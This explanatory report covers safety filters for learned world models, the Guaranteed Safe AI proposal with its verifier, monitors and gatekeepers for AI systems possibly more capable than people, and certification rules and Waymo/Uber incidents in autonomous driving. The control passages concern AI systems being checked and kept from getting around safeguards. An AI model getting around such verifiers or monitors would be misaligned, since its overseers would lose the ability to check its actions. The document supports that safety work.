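Two earlier filters check for warning signs within the learned networks. UNISafe trains several dynamics networks and treats a state as unsafe if their predictions disagree. ACoFi checks whether the value estimate for one step is consistent with the estimate for the next. Cao and Bansal tested both on a simulated car with a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in the 1,500 training runs. UNISafe's predictions still agreed inside the zone, because all its networks had learned from the same dry-road data.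 ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. In the run they show, the car hit an obstacle with either filter.

### Measuring the error while the robot moves

Cao and Bansal's own method compares the model's prediction with what the cameras then show. At each step it records the distance between the predicted and the updated latent state,

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

and uses recent errors to choose a radius r. It then replaces the safety value of the next state with the lowest value nearby:

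V̄(ẑₜ₊₁) = min of V(z) over all z within r of ẑₜ₊₁

Suppose the latent state is a single number, with V(z) = z − 2, a predicted next state of 3 and a threshold of 0.15. The value at the predicted state is 1. If recent errors give a radius of 0.3, the lowest value within that radius is 0.7, which is above the threshold, so the command passes. If the radius grows to 0.9, the lowest value falls to 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the safe policy takes over.

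The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a version of conformal prediction that doesn't need exchangeable steps. Its setting αₜ determines which of the recorded errors to use as the radius: at 0.2, roughly the 80th percentile. After each step, the setting changes by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where α is the target miss rate and missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. The setting is therefore stable when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take it from 0.2 to zero, where the radius becomes infinite.

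An infinite radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing real, so Cao and Bansal cap it at q_max. For the simulated arm, they took the 90th percentile of the errors in each of 100 recorded runs, then the 95th percentile of those 100 numbers, which gave a cap of 2.0. The radius starts at the cap, when the filter has little data.

### What the theorem covers

The updates to αₜ add up to λ times the difference between the permitted and the actual number of misses. The setting can't go far below 0, because an infinite radius allows no misses, and a similar argument keeps it from going far above 1. Without the cap, the average miss rate must therefore approach α for any sequence of errors. Cao and Bansal's theorem adds the misses that the cap may cause. For the settings above, it states that with a probability of at least 95%, the share of misses in a run of T steps is at most

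0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

where 0.1 is the allowance for the cap and 17/T is the time the rule needs to adapt. For 100 steps, the limit is 47%. In their hardware tests, looser settings raised the allowance for the cap to 0.25 and lowered the probability to 75%. At 15 steps per second, the theorem then permits misses in 56% of a ten-second run, and rules out nothing in a run of two seconds.

The theorem limits how often misses happen but not when, so they could all fall in the moments before an accident. A step without a miss isn't necessarily safe either. The method allows for an error only in the next latent state. V is computed as if f were right at every step after that, whereas the opponent in the reachability game acts at every step. The measured error also depends on the encoder. If the encoder leaves the vase out of the latent state, the prediction and the update can agree perfectly while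 the arm knocks the vase over.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee. They add that the theorem holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and they may not be if the recordings contain no recovery manoeuvres. The theorem is about prediction errors, and the evidence that the robot is safer comes from experiments.

### The vase and the tomato

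On the slippery road, the measured error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time. This was one illustrative case, and the test with the globe and vase was larger. Its world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures of the methods compared and about as many successes as the others.

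Cao and Bansal then deliberately made the model wrong by doubling or halving the time step it assumed, or by feeding it camera images up to four steps old. The new filter had the highest success rate in these tests and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe failed even less often, but it often stalled because it classed so many states as unfamiliar. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before. After an intervention, the ordinary controller had to resume from a position it had never been trained to handle.

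The hardware test used a robot arm to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The experimenters replayed 20 recorded throws that had succeeded and 20 that had missed, with every combination of three conditions and four filters, for 480 runs in total.

| Condition | Result for the recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | All four filters rescued a significant number |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan | The new filter and UNISafe rescued many, the other two few |
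| Camera images ten steps old | The best rival rescued half as many as the new filter |

With only 20 recorded failures per condition, even a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. Replaying fixed commands also makes the comparison cleaner than normal use, where the controller would react to each intervention. Searching for the lowest value raised the filter's computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 milliseconds available.

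### A wrong prediction or a failed transfer?

Wang and colleagues warn against automatically blaming the world model when a robot that worked in simulation fails on hardware, because the same failure can have two causes that need different repairs. The robot may carry out the command as intended, but the world responds differently from the prediction. Or the prediction may be right for the intended action, but the hardware does something else or acts too late.

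Suppose a car's model predicts that the car will decelerate at 8 m/s² under full braking, but it decelerates at only 5 m/s². If the brakes applied full pressure on a wet road, the prediction was wrong. If a sticking valve applied only five-eighths of the pressure on a dry road, the prediction for full braking may still be accurate. The deceleration is the same in both cases, and Wang and colleagues point out that telling them apart requires records of the executed actions and the states, as well as the final outcome.

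The error e in Cao and Bansal's method can't separate these causes, since it rose both when the car slipped and when the images were late. This is useful for a filter that has to act immediately, because the filter can respond without a diagnosis, but it is a problem if engineers use the same errors to retrain the model.

A safety filter can corrupt the data used to train a model. Suppose a network commands the car to accelerate and the filter brakes instead. If the log pairs the network's command with the outcome, a model trained on it learns that accelerating slows the car. Wang and colleagues explain that a model of the plant must use the executed command. The network's command is valid only for a model of the plant and filter together.

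### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend model-based guarantees far beyond vehicles and robot arms, to AI systems that may be more capable than people. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
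- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier checks it or its outputs against the world model and the safety specification. The argument for this work is that testing can't support high confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

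Their definition demands a lot of the world model. It should cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification, and overestimate the range of outcomes where possible. They rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
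| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The latent models in Cao and Bansal's robots are at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that one system could mix levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its social surroundings. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose instead listing a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues did this on a small scale by letting the other car brake or accelerate at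 any moment within stated limits.

They also give a simple rule for a model that may be wrong. If it fails with a probability of at most ε per step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the earlier error bound for probabilistic models, so ε = 0.001 guarantees only 37% over 1,000 steps. The bound also provides no way to determine ε, and Huang and colleagues' impossibility result means that finite data can't establish a limit on ε without further assumptions.

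### The case that the world is too complicated

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

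Biology is the hardest test case. Proponents had suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably refuse to make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything it states is true. For example, a proof could rely on a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature itself. A model for a virus could leave out the rest of the body and cover only whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and it still needs a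 model of protein binding that never misses a dangerous match.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives a simpler answer in the discussion below the same article. The synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list that a safety board had approved, and the proof would show that no AI system could get around the list. The machine wouldn't predict anything about biology. The board would make the biological judgements, and the proof wouldn't cover them.

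The two sides disagree less about social settings than their titles suggest. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, but a better fit for electrical grids and supply chains, whose science is well understood. In the same discussion, a critic who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper complains that advocates restrict the method to closed, well-understood domains, which excludes natural language, when they discuss feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for the method's importance. This is a fair objection to any claim that the method would make today's general-purpose AI safe. It has less force against Ammann's narrower claim that the method is worth funding but won't solve every AI risk.

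Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system has to predict the world well to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan, so if such systems are possible, accurate models are too. But a safety proof needs a model that covers every state the system could reach, and a plan can succeed with a model that is accurate only for the states it passes through. People also can't audit a model inside a neural network.

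### Short horizons and monitors

Another reply is to guarantee less. Martinez Suñe, now the science lead of a British programme on these methods, answers Dickson that the aim is a measured limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. Ammann adds that engineers can verify a system for a short period, then verify it again or shut it down. By the formula above, a period of 50 steps with ε = 0.001 gives a 95% guarantee, but the guarantee over twenty such periods, or 1,000 steps, is still 37%. Short periods help only if model errors are detected at the end of one period and corrected before the next.

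Ammann proposes a monitor with a backup controller, as in Simplex, to handle cases where the real system departs from the model. Ammann's example of a useful simplified model comes from Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. Its developers used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat, which was the hardest part to simulate. The robot beats most people, but the simplification has no proven error limit, so a monitor would have to detect when the real ball departs from the model's prediction.

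Monitoring is useful even to someone who believes the guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor checks the condition. The critic who complained about switching claims considers monitoring an excellent idea, but goes too far in saying that it would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee. With a monitor, safety depends on how fast it responds and how good the fallback is, and both can fail when the model does.

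A wide enough set of possible behaviours will include even what people actually do, but the controller may then have no safe command left, like the controller that faced residuals of up to 0.95. For example, a driver who may swerve at any moment could hit any car in the next lane. To prove anything useful, engineers have to exclude some physically possible behaviour, and they need evidence about people to justify excluding it.

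### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to demonstrate advanced AI in safety-critical physical systems with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

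Both parts of the plan have changed. ARIA cancelled a phase that would have trained specialised AI systems, because general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, November 2025). The £18 million for that phase went to software tools for modelling and proof. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

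The programme has also moved away from physical machines for now. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, although the first round may run to completion. One first-round project models pharmaceutical supply chains, drawing on interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Ammann is now the director and Dalrymple an adviser.

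ARIA's stated reasons are speed and urgency, and it hasn't concluded that physical systems are impossible to model. Energy and transport remain among the later goals. Still, the programme will probably produce its first large results where modelling is easiest. People designed programming languages and processors and can write down what each instruction is supposed to do, but they have no such specification for how wet asphalt behaves.

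### What cheaper proofs leave open

AI could make it much easier to prove software correct. Engineers have already proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct. Ammann reports that verified components of this kind withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of proof has scaled poorly with the size of the system. ARIA is funding its eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

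Language models' mistakes in such proofs don't matter, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI then has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so an error in a long proof is very unlikely to get past it.

The checker tests whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't test the assumptions themselves, which may be very specific. For example, a proof that a program never crashes might assume that its input stays below a set size, so it wouldn't cover longer inputs. Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine those most carefully.

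A proof about a physical system assumes a model of the plant. The proof that the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle takes a braking rate of 8 m/s² as an input, so it would pass any checker even on a rainy day, when the car may brake more slowly. If proofs are quick to produce, they can still help engineers decide what to measure. Engineers could repeat the proof for hundreds of braking rates, tyre models and reaction times, and find that the car is safe with any braking above 6.7 m/s². Somebody would then have to test whether the brakes exceed that rate on a wet road.

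## How do certification rules treat conditions that nobody modelled?

No regulator can list everything a car or an aircraft may meet. Under certification rules, the developer instead declares the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, argues that it is safe in them, and gives it a way to detect when it has left them and reach a safe state. The declared conditions are called the *operational design domain* (ODD). For a car, they usually include road types, speed range, lighting and weather.

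The scheme resembles the formula A → G from temporal-logic synthesis, in which the system must satisfy guarantee G only while the environment satisfies assumption A.

| Step in practice | Counterpart in a proof | Where practice is looser |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the domain | The model's assumptions | "Light rain" replaces a bound on the braking rate |
| Argue safety inside it | A proof for every run the model allows | The evidence is a sample of runs plus judgement |
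| Detect the exit | A monitor | The sensors may not measure what matters |
| Reach a safe state | A verified fallback | Often nobody has proved that it works outside the domain |

An operational design domain (ODD) lists conditions that a person can name, but most of the assumptions in a proof aren't conditions like that. For example, if a car's domain is "dry roads up to 20 m/s", a patch of spilled diesel on a sunny day can cut the car's braking to 5 m/s² without taking the car outside the domain.

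The formula A → G permits any behaviour once A is false, but in practice a vehicle that leaves its domain must still meet some requirements. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the state's draft rules for heavy automated vehicles, gives the example of a driverless truck that police send on a detour outside its ODD. The truck may then have to move to a *minimal risk condition*, such as a controlled stop.

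Both the detection and the stop can go wrong. In May 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its software because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). (NHTSA is the US regulator of vehicle safety.) The cars had detected the water, but their response was too weak. The opposite happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

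### Hazards without a fault

Car makers have long had a standard for faults, ISO 26262, which deals with broken sensors, failed chips and software errors. But the lidar in the hallway experiment wasn't broken when a shiny wall deflected its beam. ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, covers hazards of this kind, where everything works as designed and the design isn't good enough for the situation. The standard calls the weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. It sorts scenarios into a grid, shown here with examples for a car:

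| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Braking on a dry road | An odd billboard that nobody has tested and that doesn't affect the car |
| **Unsafe** | Braking on a wet road, once someone has measured it | A shiny wall that hides itself from the lidar, before the first crash |

Engineers shrink the known unsafe part by improving the design or by excluding conditions from the ODD. They use tests and field data to find unknown unsafe scenarios, which then move into the known part. The standard requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but not to find every unknown unsafe scenario.

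That argument needs an estimate of what the engineers haven't seen. A formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's gives a rough estimate. Suppose engineers have logged 10,000 unusual encounters, and 40 of these are each the only one of their kind in the log. The chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new kind will be.

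### The Uber crash in Tempe

"Known" in this grid means known to the people who designed the system. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US but can't issue rules, found in its 2019 report that Uber's system was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although everyone knows that people do this.

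The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was doing about 44 mph, or 20 m/s, so she was more than 100 m away. The braking car used as an example throughout this report needs 35 m to stop from that speed. Uber's software classed her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or as moving along the lane when she was walking across it.

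The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did nothing for one second, because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The car never left its operational design domain (ODD), so detecting an exit couldn't have helped. The fallback was a human operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk as a contributing factor. The search for triggering conditions that ISO 21448 calls for would very likely have included a pedestrian crossing mid-block, but the standard didn't exist yet.

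### Arguing that a system is safe enough

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, deals with the whole argument. The developer has to write a *safety case*, which consists of claims, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. For the braking car, a small part might look like this:

- Claim: the car stops before any stationary obstacle in its lane.
- Reasoning: it detects obstacles at 60 m or more, and with any braking above 5 m/s² it needs at most 50 m.
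- Evidence: detection tests, brake tests, and a proof that connects them.

UL 4600 contains long lists of things that the safety case must address, many taken from past mistakes, but it doesn't set a pass mark or a number of test miles. It requires an independent assessment and *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements made in operation that would reveal a false claim. If cars in service keep detecting obstacles at only 45 m, a premise of the example above is false, even if nobody has crashed.

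A safety case makes assumptions visible, which a test score doesn't, but developers write it about their own product and want it to succeed. After a Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found the aircraft's safety case riddled with errors. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Hazards that nobody wrote down are also harder for an assessor to find than bad inferences.

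### Aviation: guidance and proposals

Europe's rules for machine learning in aircraft are unfinished (EASA, 2026). The second concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, came out in March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. A further proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to add these to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

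A third concept paper, open for comment from June to August 2026, matters most for learned controllers. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning and of operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

The guidance on data is more explicit than anything in the driving rules described below. Applicants must show how they selected and labelled their data, why the data represent the declared operating domain, and that their verification left no gaps in that domain. After approval, someone must watch for falling performance and for *data drift*, a gradual change in the kind of inputs the system receives.

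Literal completeness is hard to show. If a domain has ten dimensions, such as visibility and runway slope, and each has five levels, there are almost 10 million combinations. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives, so each applicant has to propose a method and defend it. That leaves room for better methods, but two applicants could mean quite different standards of evidence by "representative".

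### Driving: new rules, mostly not yet in force

A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with the same technical requirements, because countries belong to two different treaties. Countries in one treaty work the rules into their own law, while countries in the other recognise each other's approvals. The text for the second treaty, Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified that treaty's members that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

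The rules require a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring for as long as the vehicles are in use. According to session records at GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, also stresses that the rules set no single performance figure to meet.

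That is a sensible choice for conditions nobody has modelled, because a fixed test can include only modelled conditions, but it moves the difficulty to the assessor. The rules also have gaps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British working paper from September 2026 that found some requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment, and some assessments with no matching requirement. Other papers from that autumn raise open questions about what a car should do after leaving its ODD, and about *end-to-end* systems, in which one neural network does everything from reading the cameras to choosing the manoeuvre.

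China's own compulsory standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to another GlobalAutoRegs (2026) entry. The US took part in the UN work, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country must start a process for adopting such rules but may conclude that it can't adopt them. For now, NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance, plans to include chapters on safety cases, testing and remote assistance, and is taking comments until July 2027. Its compulsory tools are incident reports, investigations and recalls, which it uses mainly after something has gone wrong.

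### How much may simulation count?

Regulators accept simulation as evidence, but not as sufficient evidence on its own. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulator results once they have shown that the simulator is credible. They must establish what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are trained, and whether it suits the system being approved in its operational design domain (ODD).

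The last criterion is the hardest to meet. In the robot-arm tests by Badithela and colleagues, one simulator was useful only for comparing easy starting positions with a hard one. For this reason, a French position paper from IRT SystemX (2020) gives physical tests two roles. Track tests measure the car's performance in dangerous manoeuvres and also help to check the simulator. Tests on open roads check whether the declared ODD matches the roads.

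Developers tend to give simulation more weight, partly because they have no other way to study rare crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), who worked at Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo car in place of each driver. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about mistakes that people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, because those aren't in the crash records.

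Waymo also used a model to compare its car with a human driver after the car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). But the comparison assumes the human was in the same situation, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached the school more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how the car is meant to behave near schools.

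### What clean miles can show

The rule of thumb for clean test runs applies to road miles too: n miles without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate per mile below

3/n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would need to drive to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the American average of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. It would need 275 million miles without a death, or 435 million miles if one death occurred during the test. More common events need much less driving, and for crashes reported to the police, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough.

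The calculation assumes that the system and the mix of conditions stay the same, but in a fleet both usually change before long. If 3,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they reach 275 million miles in two and a half years. If the developer replaces the software every eleven weeks, each version drives only 23 million miles, which supports a limit of 13 deaths per 100 million miles, about twelve times the human rate. To count the older miles as well, the developer has to argue that the changes can't have made the car more dangerous, and the bound doesn't support that argument.

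A car's failure rate can change in a new city because the mix of conditions is different. Suppose a car mishandles 1% of its encounters with one kind of junction, and at home it meets such a junction every 10,000 miles on average. It then fails about once per million miles, and has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. That failure-free record would support an upper bound of three failures per million miles. In a city where these junctions are ten times as common, the same car fails about ten times per million miles.

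The *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the consultancy HORIBA MIRA, proposes a separate description of the actual deployment location alongside the general operational design domain (ODD), because some evidence in the safety case, such as a safety review of the route, applies only there. The fuller version of the framework also uses in-service monitoring to check the safety case's assumptions.

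There is less agreement about updates. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to a UN group that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including its data and model changes, so that each update would not need a new approval. Quick updates help remove faults but can also introduce them.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the flashing stops. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

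The software had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. The feature had been there for some time without causing this behaviour, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

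Two reasonable requirements conflicted, and a change in one part of the software exposed the conflict in another part. No component had broken, and a school bus on a city street was well within the operational design domain (ODD). Under ISO 21448, this was an unknown unsafe scenario, even though its elements were familiar. An argument for still counting miles driven before a software change as evidence would have to rule out this kind of interaction, since a reviewer who checked only the code for priority vehicles would have found nothing new.

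Waymo found the fault by monitoring its cars in service. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers noticed a rising rate of such events and identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In December it declared a formal recall.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the fix, but that can't explain the case of 12 January 2026, which the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes in a preliminary account.

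An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car's software was uncertain and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the right question, which was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and that one answer was enough for the car to drive past the bus. Five human drivers passed it too, and nobody was hurt. The recalled fault played no visible part in the incident. In October 2026, a British paper to the UN working group suggested considering new requirements for remote assistance.

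By late January 2026, Austin had recorded 23 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta had recorded nine. On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

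The 3/n bound gives a rough upper limit on the citation rate from that record. Waymo says that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week over 20 weeks of term without a citation, the citation rate is below 3/40,000, or about one per 13,000 encounters. The violation rate could be higher, because a driverless car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it and the police follow up. And if Waymo has changed the software since March, only part of those 20 weeks applies to the version now on the road.
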